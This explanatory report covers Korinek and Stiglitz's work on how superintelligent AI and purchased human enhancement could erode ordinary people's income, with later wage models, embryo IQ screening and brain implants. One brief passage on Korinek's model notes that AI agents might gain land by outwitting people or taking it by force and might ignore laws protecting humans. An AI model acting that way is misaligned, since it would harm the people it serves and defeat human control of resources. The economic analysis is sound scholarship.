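# Korinek and Stiglitz on superintelligence, human enhancement and the economic future of ordinary humans

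## What did Korinek and Stiglitz set out to explain, and how can human labor lose its value?

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* is a working paper that the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz published in December 2017. Most of it concerns the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on wages, jobs and inequality. In the last section before the conclusions, which they call "somewhat more speculative", Korinek and Stiglitz look further ahead to superintelligence, meaning intelligence well above the human level, whether in a machine or in an enhanced human. They argue that ordinary humans could lose the income they need to live, even in a world that AI has made far richer.

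Stiglitz, of Columbia University, shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others. Korinek was then at Johns Hopkins University and later moved to the University of Virginia. They presented the work in Toronto in September 2017 at *Economics of Artificial Intelligence, Fall 2017*, the first conference on the subject held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization. The organizers, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, wanted to set a research agenda for economists working on AI. The University of Chicago Press published the paper in 2019 as chapter 14 of the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

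Korinek and Stiglitz regard the distribution of income as the main economic problem that AI poses. A new technology lets an economy produce more, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Korinek and Stiglitz write that economists who stop there set themselves too easy a goal, because they also have to explain how the compensation could come about. Workers who lose their living to a machine and receive nothing in return have good reason to oppose it. On this view, the Luddites, who fought automation in the English textile industry around 1800, acted rationally.

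Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that compensating workers is efficient as well as fair. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would insure themselves against any technology that destroyed the value of their work, and the innovators would now be paying workers. No such insurance exists, because workers or their ancestors would have had to buy it before anyone could describe AI well enough to write it into a contract. Redistribution from winners to losers serves as a substitute.

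In the speculative section, Korinek and Stiglitz consider what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. In one scenario, wealthy people buy technology that raises their own abilities, and everyone else falls further behind. In the other, AI agents (systems that act in the economy for their own ends) develop separately from humans and compete with them for scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz think it plausible that the scenarios differ only in the short run, since enhanced humans might in time resemble a separate species. Both scenarios assume that the social and economic system survives the arrival of superintelligence, and the possibility that AI wipes out humanity appears only in a footnote.

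Korinek and Stiglitz cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's early prediction of AGI in 2029 and a median expert estimate of about 2040 to 2050 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forecasts have since diverged. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century.

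### Machine labor and the wage

The economics behind both scenarios starts from a small model of worker-replacing progress, which is technological change that adds machine labor to the economy. Machine labor is work by machines that can fully substitute for human work. Korinek and Stiglitz write total output as

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is capital such as buildings and conventional equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. H and M enter as a sum, so an employer can swap a unit of one for a unit of the other and produce exactly as much. The function has constant returns to scale: doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Competition sets the wage equal to the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit, which they write as F_L.

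Now add one small unit of machine labor. It raises output by F_L and earns F_L, so its owner receives the whole of the increase. Other incomes change all the same. Labor has become more plentiful relative to capital, which pushes the wage down and the return to capital up. Since the owner of the new machine already has all the extra output, capital can gain only what the existing labor loses. The proof takes two lines. With constant returns, the payments to labor and capital add up to total output:

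(H + M) × F_L + K × F_K = F

Differentiating both sides with respect to M, and cancelling the F_L that then appears on each side, leaves

(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

The first term is the fall in the wage bill and the second is the rise in capital's income. The result also holds if the other input is land, skilled labor or entrepreneurship.

Korinek and Stiglitz put no numbers into this model, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. The calculations use Y = K^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3), a common textbook form in which human and machine labor together earn two thirds of output. Human labor, H, is fixed at one unit.

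| Situation | Output | Human wage | Income of machine owners | Income of capital or land owners | Human share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, M = 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| K = 1, M = 7 | 4 | 1/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 | 1/12 |
| K = 8, M = 7 | 8 | 2/3 | 14/3 | 8/3 | 1/12 |
| Land = 1, M = 63 | 16 | 1/6 | 21/2 | 16/3 | 1/96 |

When seven units of machine labor arrive, output quadruples and the wage halves. Capital owners gain 1 unit of output, but human workers lose only 1/3 of a unit. The other 2/3 comes from the machines, because each new machine lowers the earnings of the machines already working.

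The higher return to capital encourages investment. If K grows to 8, every unit of labor again has one unit of capital to work with, and the wage returns to 2/3. Workers are then no worse off than before, provided they care about their own income and not about how it compares with other people's. But their share of output has dropped from 2/3 to 1/12, and it heads toward zero as machines multiply. This growth needs no further inventions, because people can now manufacture labor, which was once the scarcest input. However, Korinek and Stiglitz cite research by Andrew Berg and colleagues suggesting that capital could take decades to catch up, and in the meantime wages typically fall.

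Land is a fixed factor, an input nobody can produce more of, so its supply cannot catch up as capital's can. With one unit of land in place of capital, seven units of machine labor again lower the wage to 1/3, but now it stays there. With 63 units, the wage falls to 1/6, while landowners' income has grown sixteenfold. This income is rent, which the owner of a fixed factor receives because the factor is scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz expect real wages to fall wherever a fixed factor limits growth, with the factor's owners absorbing the gains. Land can hurt workers even if production does not depend on it, because people also need somewhere to live. In their example, the rich take the best locations near a city's center, and workers move to the edge and spend more time commuting.

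If wages fall below the cost of living, workers cannot feed themselves well enough to remain productive, so employers have no reason to hire them at that wage. Without government support, the result is unemployment. Stiglitz described this mechanism for developing countries in 1976, and he and Korinek return to the danger of unemployment when they discuss superintelligence.

### Taxing the rents

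Most taxes change what people do. A tax on wages may lead them to work less, and a tax on new equipment may lead firms to buy less of it. But a tax on land rent doesn't change the amount of land, so the government can give the revenue to workers without reducing output. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz think worker-replacing progress could leave everyone better off, or at least nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

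The rents are also large enough to compensate workers. In the model, the landowners' gain equals the combined loss of human and machine labor, so it is at least as large as the workers' loss. With one unit of land and seven units of machine labor, rent rises from 1/3 to 4/3. If a tax moves 1/3 from landowners to workers, workers' income returns to 2/3 and landowners keep 1, three times what they had at the start. A somewhat higher tax would make both groups richer than before.

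Korinek and Stiglitz extend the argument to capital that already existed when the machines arrived, since its owners receive a windfall they did nothing to earn. This is harder to put into practice because tax officials would have to tell old capital from new, and a tax that also hit new capital would discourage the investment that brings the wage back up. If governments cannot transfer money directly from innovators to workers, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest changing the length of patents and taxing capital for the workers' benefit. Shorter patents bring cheaper products to everyone sooner but weaken the incentive to innovate. The capital tax can make up workers' losses as long as the supply of capital does not shrink too much in response.

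None of this shows that governments would compensate workers. Korinek and Stiglitz leave the politics outside the scope of the paper, though they observe that increasingly rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution. In their account, innovators had an interest in public education during the industrial revolution because they needed skilled workers, but smart enough machines would remove that interest.

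### Later theory of wages after AGI

The 2017 model treats a machine as a complete substitute for a worker from the start. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, instead divide work into many small tasks, some much harder to automate than others. As computing improves, capital can take over harder tasks. The tasks complement each other, so while some still require people, a larger capital stock makes human work more valuable. Automation makes it less valuable by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital.

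As machines become able to do more tasks, wages can rise and then fall suddenly. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and strong complementarity between tasks, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Once machines can do 10/11 of tasks, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

The speed of automation also affects wages, if some tasks always remain too hard to automate. The formulas and parameter values that Korinek and Suh use imply that wages keep growing in the long run as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than 18% a year. Up to 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Above 18%, capital cannot accumulate fast enough and wages collapse.

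If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy that reaches full automation in 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Output meanwhile grows far faster than it does today. The 2017 case is less harsh because workers use the new capital, and its accumulation brings the wage back to its old level. After full automation, every additional unit of capital can do the workers' jobs.

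A fixed factor makes matters worse here too. Korinek and Suh took a scenario of slow, steady automation, in which wages would otherwise rise indefinitely, and added an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of output. Wages then peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years labor was no longer scarce. This happened even though there were always some tasks that only humans could do, because the shortage of the fixed factor slowed capital accumulation and automation outpaced it.

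*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, is more reassuring about wages. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AGI can do all work given enough computing resources, and that those resources grow without limit. A person's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing needed to replicate that person's work. Labor's share of income goes to zero, as in the 2017 paper, but total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level.

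In Restrepo's proof, a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they produce and earn what people did before AGI. A competitive economy already maximizes total output, so this move cannot raise it. The work they give up in the AGI economy must therefore be worth at least as much as what they produce in the zone, which means their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as their old ones. This result depends on starting from an economy with no computing resources or other capital. Korinek and Suh start from one in which capital has already raised wages, so wages have further to fall.

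Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if output also depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. In the land example with seven units of machine labor, the departing workers would face four times the old rent. He expects the effect to be limited, partly because AGI should help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the total of wages and returns to scarce factors would still rise. This holds in the example, where the wage falls from 2/3 to 1/3 but wages and land rents combined rise from 1 to 5/3. Without a tax on rents, landowners receive all of that increase, and a worker who owns no land is left with half the former income.

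## What happens if only the wealthy can buy greater intelligence?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's mental or physical abilities above what human biology allows. In the first of their two scenarios, Korinek and Stiglitz consider how it could affect inequality. Differences in intelligence among people are fairly small compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. But if people could buy greater intelligence, the richest might become ten or a hundred times as productive as everyone else, or more.

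The wealthy would have strong reasons to keep buying enhancements, because rivals could overtake anyone who stopped. The pressure is greatest in winner-take-all markets, where the best performer gets most of the reward, and among people who care mainly about how their income compares with other people's. Each enhancement also makes its buyer more productive, which brings in money for the next one. Korinek and Stiglitz find it hard to imagine how a society could avoid this dynamic unless it acted in advance.

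People who cannot afford the latest technology would have to rely on what is in the public domain, such as inventions whose patents have expired. Korinek and Stiglitz expect faster innovation to widen the gap. They give no figures, but suppose an enhancement takes 20 years, the usual term of a patent, to become available to everyone. If the productivity that the best enhancements make possible doubles every 20 years, the richest people are twice as productive as those who rely on the public domain. If it doubles every ten years, they are four times as productive, and if it doubles every two years, about a thousand times. The ratio grows only when innovation speeds up; at a steady pace, it stays the same while everyone improves.

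Ordinary people can fall behind enhanced people without becoming poorer. To an employer, an enhanced worker who does the work of eight people may be equivalent to one ordinary worker plus seven machines. In that case enhancement lowers ordinary wages just as machine labor does, at least until the capital stock grows to match the larger supply of labor. But if enhanced people need ordinary people to work alongside them, ordinary wages could rise.

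### Who would get access?

Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement with healthcare, which maintains the human body rather than improving it. Some countries treat healthcare as a basic right, while in others access depends more on ability to pay. In the United States, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor has grown in recent decades, which Korinek and Stiglitz attribute partly to unequal access and to increasingly expensive treatments that only some patients can afford. The gap between countries is even larger. Citing United Nations figures from 2015, they write that people in the richest countries can expect to live two thirds longer than people in the least developed ones, or about 83 years rather than 50.

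Korinek and Stiglitz think societies could make very different choices about enhancement, as they have about healthcare. But enhancing one worker can put a competitor out of work, whereas treating one patient rarely harms anyone else. Performance-enhancing drugs, which Korinek and Stiglitz mention in a footnote, are a closer comparison in this respect. Sports authorities regulate these drugs strictly, but other areas of life have no such regulation. A sports federation can enforce a ban because it decides who may compete. A government that banned enhancement would give up the extra output of enhanced workers, and its wealthy citizens might buy the technology abroad.

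Korinek and Stiglitz want policymakers to equalize access to enhancement, but they do not describe a program for doing so. Their argument implies that as the technology improved, a government would have to keep paying for people who could not afford it, because a free version that was 20 years old would leave the gap in place. Shorter patents would make cheaper versions available sooner, but still after a delay. Even if a rich country provided enhancement to all its citizens, that would not help people in poor countries.

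### Enhanced humans as a separate species

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if the richest enhanced humans moved far enough away from everyone else, they would effectively be a separate species of AI agent. They use "species" in an economic sense, for groups that differ greatly in productivity, whether or not the groups could have children together. They borrow an image from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls the two classes "the gods" and "the useless". According to an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Harari's book *Homo Deus* describes wealthy elites re-engineering their brains and bodies, while people who cannot afford to do so lose their economic role. The two groups would then compete for scarce resources, as humans and machines do in the second scenario.

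The comparison with AI agents fits some kinds of enhancement better than others. Korinek and Stiglitz have in mind people whose abilities depend increasingly on the state of technology and less on human biology. Someone who did most of their thinking with computer hardware would fit that description, but someone whose parents had chosen favorable genes would still have an ordinary human body and brain, with ordinary needs.

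### Would the gap last?

Enhancement might become cheap and spread to everyone, as many technologies have. In the example with a 20-year delay, everyone would catch up 20 years after the last improvement. A lasting gap in ability therefore requires the technology to keep improving. A gap in wealth could last longer, because early buyers could use their lead to buy land and companies, which they would still own after everyone else had caught up.

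Cheap AI could also reduce the advantage of being clever, a possibility the economist Glenn Loury (2026) considered in an essay for the online magazine *UnHerd*. If AI substitutes for human intelligence, it could help people of average ability as eyeglasses helped people with poor sight, who no longer had to give up reading, driving or fine craftwork. A nurse practitioner with diagnostic software, for example, might make some judgments nearly as well as a specialist. If AI instead complements human intelligence, the cleverest people gain the most. A top lawyer could search far more case law with AI and would still be better than others at seeing which cases matter.

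Loury expects AI to mainly complement high ability in the near to medium term, so that inequality rises before any wider spread of the technology reduces it. He also thinks that access to AI tools matters less than the conditions in which people learn to use them well, which favor families with stable homes and good schools. If he is right, giving everyone the same enhancement would not produce equal results. But his argument is about people who use AI as a tool, and it depends on human judgment keeping its value, which is doubtful once AGI arrives.

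Enhanced people might also fail to keep up with machines. Korinek and Stiglitz contrast the slow-changing biology of unenhanced humans with computing power per dollar, which they say doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, computing would become about a thousand times cheaper in 20 years, which is roughly how long a child whose parents selected their genes would take to grow up and start work. People can replace an implant, but the brain it connects to still needs food, sleep and years of education. Letting the implant do more of the thinking would help a person keep up, but their brain would then contribute less.

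Wealthy people could also buy machines instead of enhancing themselves, and keep what the machines earned. Inequality might be just as extreme, but it would then be between people who owned machines and people who did not.

### What people can buy now

Parents can already pay to select embryos for predicted intelligence. A couple goes through in vitro fertilization (IVF), which may produce several embryos. A company then analyzes each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, an estimate of a trait or disease risk. The parents use these scores to choose which embryo to transfer to the uterus. The procedure does not alter DNA, so it can only select a child the couple might have had anyway.

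At least two companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, offer embryo tests for intelligence (Live Science, 2026). Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF (Komando, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, 2026). NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) put the top price for embryo screening at $50,000, excluding IVF. The companies told NPR they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents.

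Nucleus advertises a difference of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The company's own method gives the top embryo an expected advantage of about 7.2 points over an average one, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Komando cites an outside analysis that put that advantage nearer 5. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 points and reports that Herasight has accused Nucleus of making misleading predictions. Nucleus's figures are projections from a model it tested on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, not measurements of children born after selection.

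A short calculation shows why the gain is modest. IQ has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15 points in the general population. If the scores of siblings have a correlation of 0.5, which is typical, the standard deviation within a family is about 10.6 points. Nucleus's model explains about 19% of the variation among siblings, so its predictions have a standard deviation of

√0.19 × 10.6 ≈ 4.6 points

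The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of about 7 points. The best of twenty is on average 1.87 above, so doubling the number of embryos adds only about 1.5 points. More money therefore buys little more intelligence, even for a couple who can produce twenty embryos.

A gain of 7 points would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. That might matter to a family, but it is well within the existing human range. The scenario involves people who are orders of magnitude more productive. Also, a child selected in 2026 would not start work until the 2040s.

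Even the modest gain is disputed. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Radar Digital reports that Nucleus disagreed and planned to appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening even for disease, and rejects its use to select traits. The society's ethics committee pointed out that the underlying data come mostly from adults of Western European origin, that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for ranking them to make much difference, and that selecting for one trait may unintentionally affect others.

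Access to embryo screening already depends on wealth, much as Korinek and Stiglitz feared for enhancement. The society's committee notes that insurance does not cover the screening, and Live Science adds that Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income Americans, does not pay for IVF. There also seems to be demand. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

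Brain-computer interfaces are closer to the merger of human and machine that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, but so far researchers have mainly used them to restore lost abilities. In a typical system, electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement pick up signals when a paralyzed person tries to move or speak. Software turns the signals into cursor movements, letters or words. The company Neuralink had 21 trial participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Several controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people with a mouse, and participants typed at up to 40 words a minute.

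In a separate trial, researchers from Brown University and Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested a typing implant in two people with paralysis. One reached 22 words a minute, which according to Live in the Future is 81% of the average smartphone typing speed of able-bodied people in the same age group.

These devices require brain surgery and can fail. Blackwell (2026) reports in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* that 85% of the electrodes stopped working in Neuralink's first patient. Live in the Future reports that China has approved a brain implant for commercial use. Neuralink, however, was still running an early feasibility study in November 2025. According to Contrary Research, the company plans to explore voluntary enhancement once the technology has matured and proved safe. For now, a healthy person would gain little from such an implant.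 Neuralink's goal for its speech trial is 140 words a minute, the speed of ordinary conversation, and communicating faster with a computer would not in itself make anyone more intelligent.

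## How could AI agents price ordinary humans out, and what would protect them?

The second scenario begins with AI agents that no human owns. Korinek and Stiglitz suppose that such agents would use resources to maintain, improve and copy themselves. Humans and AI agents would then compete in a Malthusian race for the scarce resources that each needs to survive and grow. The idea comes from an unpublished 2017 manuscript by Korinek.

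The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until people have barely enough to live on. A better harvest let more children survive, and they had to share the same land. Korinek and Stiglitz think this describes most of human history well. Advanced countries escaped over the past two centuries because production grew faster than population and people chose to have fewer children, but nothing guarantees that this will last.

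Humans and machines both use labor to produce goods, and use goods to sustain and reproduce themselves. Machines are improving quickly at both, while humans still need about as much food and living space as before. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that humans will lose the race with machines in the long run unless they take steps to prevent it.

### From early gains to fewer births

Most people might welcome the early stage. The new AI agents would put little pressure on prices and would mainly need materials, such as silicon, that people have little direct use for. Humanity as a whole would gain from trading with very productive machines. People who had what AI agents needed most, such as programming skills or intellectual property, would do especially well, but workers without useful skills would already be losing income.

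As AI agents multiplied, they would compete harder for land and energy, which humans also need. Prices would rise beyond what ordinary people could afford, and eventually people would have to cut their consumption until the population shrank. Korinek and Stiglitz think this could happen without a famine, if more and more people decided they could not afford the space, education and prospects they want for their children. They give no figures, but if women had 1.4 children each on average, about two thirds of the number needed to replace the population, eight billion people would fall to about 140 million in ten generations.

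### Korinek's model

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a set of conference slides, gives the race a mathematical form. Economists usually call what people use up consumption and what machines use up investment. Korinek treats the two alike: humans and machines both supply labor, and both absorb resources. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^a × (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−a)

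Here Y is output and T is a fixed factor such as land. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am measure how productive each human and each machine is. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent. Human and machine labor are added together, as in the 2017 paper's wage model, but now the number of humans also depends on their income. Each human needs sh units of output to subsist, and each machine needs sm. A group grows if it receives more than this per member and shrinks if it receives less.

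Machines can allow the land to support more humans, but only if

(1−a)·Am/sm > Ah/sh

In an economy with no machines, where each human produces and consumes sh, an extra human would add only (1−a)·sh to output, because the land does not grow with the population. A machine does the work of Am/Ah humans, so it would add (1−a)·sh·Am/Ah. The condition is met when this is more than the machine's own upkeep, sm. If a is 1/3 and humans and machines need the same upkeep, a machine has to be more than 1.5 times as productive as a human. One that is only 1.2 times as productive would use up more than it adds.

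### Same technology, different owners

The figures below are this report's own arithmetic, not Korinek's. They assume T = 1, a = 1/3, Ah = sh = sm = 1 and Am = 6, so a machine does the work of six humans for the same upkeep. Without machines, the land supports one unit of humans, which could stand for a billion people.

Suppose first that humans own all the land. Machines then live on their wages alone, and multiply until the wage of a machine equals its upkeep. Writing E for total labor, Lh + 6Lm, this happens when

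(2/3) × 6 / E^(1/3) = 1

which gives E = 64 and output of 64^(2/3) = 16. Since every human and every machine uses one unit, there are 16 of them in all, and they must supply 64 units of labor between them. The only combination that fits is 6.4 humans and 9.6 machines. A human's wage is only 1/6 of subsistence, and land rent supplies the other 5/6.

If machines own the land, they can spend the rent on making more machines. Their number rises to 36, at which point their upkeep uses all output. A human could earn only 1/9 of subsistence and would have no rent to make up the difference, so no humans survive.

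| Owner of the land | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage, as a share of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no machines exist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Humans | 6.4 | 9.6 | 16 | 1/6 |
| Humans 52%, machines 48% | 5 | 20 | 25 | 2/15 |
| Machines | 0 | 36 | 36 | 1/9 |

The last three rows assume the same technology and differ only in ownership. Even with only 52% of the land, humans keep most of their population, because the additional machines raise the rent on the land humans still own.

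In this model, the gains from machines lead to a larger population rather than higher living standards. Any surplus leads to more births, so every surviving human gets exactly the subsistence amount. But people now choose how many children to have. If the human population stayed at 1 and owned all the land, each person would receive 5.5 times subsistence.

Korinek also treats humans as a single owner, which hides the problem of people who own no land. Such a person earns 1/6 of subsistence even when other humans own all the land, and would need a share of the rents, through a tax or some other transfer, whether or not any AI agent ever owned property.

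Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out several ways AI agents could acquire land. They might start with some property, accumulate it legally by being more productive or more patient than humans, outwit people, or take resources by force. A computer virus already absorbs resources without permission and without being conscious. Machines could also produce for other machines, so an economy without humans would not collapse for lack of customers.

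Korinek and Stiglitz judge the outcome by how humans fare. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes that judgment explicit with a parameter, λ, that sets how much AI agents' consumption counts. At λ = 0, AI is only a tool, and any resources that unverified agents consume are pure waste. At λ = 1, the agents are humanity's successors and their consumption has value. The 36 machines in the example are therefore a total loss at λ = 0 and the largest population the land can support at λ = 1.

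### Three exceptions

Korinek then considers what happens if machine productivity keeps growing. In general, the human wage and the human population both head toward zero. His proposition allows three exceptions:

- Humans keep ownership of the fixed factors, and AI agents have no property rights.
- AI agents have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to produce what humans consume.
- AI agents cannot do without human labor in producing something essential to them.

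Ownership protects the human population but not the wage. If machines in the example become twice as productive while humans own all the land, the wage halves to 1/12 of subsistence, but the land can support about 23 humans instead of 6.4. It is harder to see how AI agents could need none of the scarce resources that humans need, because both use energy. Since AGI can by definition do all intellectual work, AI agents would have to depend on humans for something else, such as physical work that robots could not do.

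### The reservation

Korinek and Stiglitz briefly consider stopping AI progress before it gets this far. They doubt this is feasible, partly because a graduate student in a garage might build the first superhuman AI. Their main proposal relies on humans owning the scarce resources at the start. If the law prevented humans from transferring some of these resources to AI agents, people could keep using them however high the price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation".

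The law would have to restrict sales because people would be tempted to sell. Humans may be less patient than AI agents, and superintelligent agents may earn more from the same resource. Take a plot of land that yields $1,000 a year. A person who wants a 5% return would value it at $20,000, while an AI agent that would accept 2% would pay up to $50,000. If the agent could also double the yield, it would pay up to $100,000. Each sale might make sense for the seller, but the seller's descendants would own no land and could not afford to buy any.

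Energy, unlike land, is used up, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving humans permanent rights to a flow of it. Another option is a regular income that rises with resource prices. A fixed income would not be enough, because in the example the rent on the land is 36 times as high when machines own it as when there are no machines. All these protections depend on AI agents respecting the law, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote.

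How much a land reservation would help humans depends on whether they could lease the land to AI agents, which Korinek and Stiglitz do not specify. If people may only use the land themselves, it supports one unit of humans in the example, as it did before machines existed. If they may lease it but not sell it, it supports 6.4 units. A very long lease paid in advance would amount to a sale, so the law would have to limit the terms of leases.

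Providing ordinary people with an income requires funding. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AGI systems absorb so many resources for their own purposes that taxes on wages and human consumption raise too little revenue. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%.

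In February 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith proposed a milder form of the reservation, using zoning and land-use rules to set aside land and electricity for food, housing and households. He argued in the Noahpinion post *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI* that data centers could otherwise outbid farmers and home builders. A reader objected that data centers occupy very little land, which makes electricity the more pressing concern for now. Data centers also belong to companies with human owners, so the profits still go to people, though not necessarily to those whose bills go up.

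### Would wages fall below subsistence?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion about wages without assuming that AI agents own anything. He put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century. In Malthus's model, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because the population shrank and labor became scarce again. But once machines can replace workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of maintaining a machine, which may be far less than the cost of keeping a human alive.

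Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for many years. But he argues that it cannot do so forever, since even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. As innovation slows, scarce land and energy would begin to pull wages down.

The economist Phil Trammell is more cautious. He shows that full automation reliably lowers wages only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for workers and if doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output, for example because natural resources are scarce. Otherwise, wages may rise or fall. Natural resources currently receive a small share of output, so Trammell thinks their scarcity is a weak force for now.

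In Korinek's model, a small share for land delays the fall in wages but does not prevent it. If machines own the land and it receives 5% of output instead of a third, a human still ends up earning only about 1/6 of subsistence. But wages get that low only once there are about 600 trillion times as many machines as there were humans originally. Starting from one machine per human, that takes 49 doublings, which leaves a lot of time for other things to change.

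Some economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Smith argued in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that humans could keep well-paid jobs if something limited the amount of AI, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on data centers' use of energy and land. Barnett's reply to the general argument is that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a wage that someone can live on. In the example, a human can find work in the machine-owned economy, but only at 1/9 of subsistence. Smith's condition is also demanding, because the limit has to hold as AI becomes more valuable. A reservation that kept enough land and energy away from machines might provide such a limit.

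### Could technology lift the limits?

Korinek and Stiglitz raise an objection to their own argument in a footnote. Superintelligent AI might remove one resource limit after another, much as humanity seems to have avoided running out of fossil fuels. They put human energy use at about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun, and there is far more beyond Earth.

That margin would disappear quickly under rapid growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, write that AI could raise the growth rate of electricity use from 3% a year to 15%. Total energy use would take about 230 years to increase a thousandfold at 3% growth, but about 50 years at 15%. If the true share were 0.01%, reaching the limit at the faster rate would take only 16 years longer. Further growth would then require collecting sunlight that misses Earth, and eventually traveling to other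 stars.

More resources also do not help humans for long if AI agents multiply to match. In the machine-owned example, doubling the land leads to 72 machines instead of 36, and a human could still earn only 1/9 of subsistence. To keep wages up, resources would have to keep growing at least as fast as the machine workforce. New resources would help humans more if humans owned them.

### Living on assets

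People could live on income other than wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (*Life after work*, 2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because investment income would rise. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labor, so they have an interest in the outcome. But Trammell also expects most people to live eventually on investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high.

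The economist Tyler Cowen (2019), in *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a small amount of wealth could buy a lot if AI made most goods very cheap. He suggests giving everyone some land, a grant at birth or shares in a public investment fund. Cowen was the discussant for Korinek and Stiglitz's paper at the 2017 conference, but his chapter is a separate essay. Like them, he expects energy and possibly land to become the main limits on production.

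*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with an automated good, an asset in fixed supply, such as land, and a third good that serves as money. If people spend less on the automated good, they have more left to bid for the fixed asset, which can push up its price. How much of the asset each person gets depends on their purchasing power and how much of it they already own. In this model, someone with cheap software but no land may still struggle to find somewhere to live.

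Assets protect only people who own enough of them and keep them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe proposals to give every citizen income-producing assets and restrict their sale, much as a reservation would. A government that paid a basic income could likewise stop people from borrowing against future payments, as American law does for Social Security.

### The politics of redistribution

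Whether people received land, shares or cash, a government would have to maintain the system for generations. Cowen doubts that redistribution on this scale is compatible with Western democracy. He points to Brunei and Qatar, where citizens receive a lot of money from the government and foreign workers do much of the labor, an arrangement he considers similar to relying on robots. In his view, whoever controls the oil there can buy off potential opponents, and the middle class is too weak to hold the government to account. He also notes that money does not replace the status of a meaningful job, and that obvious make-work might lower a person's status.

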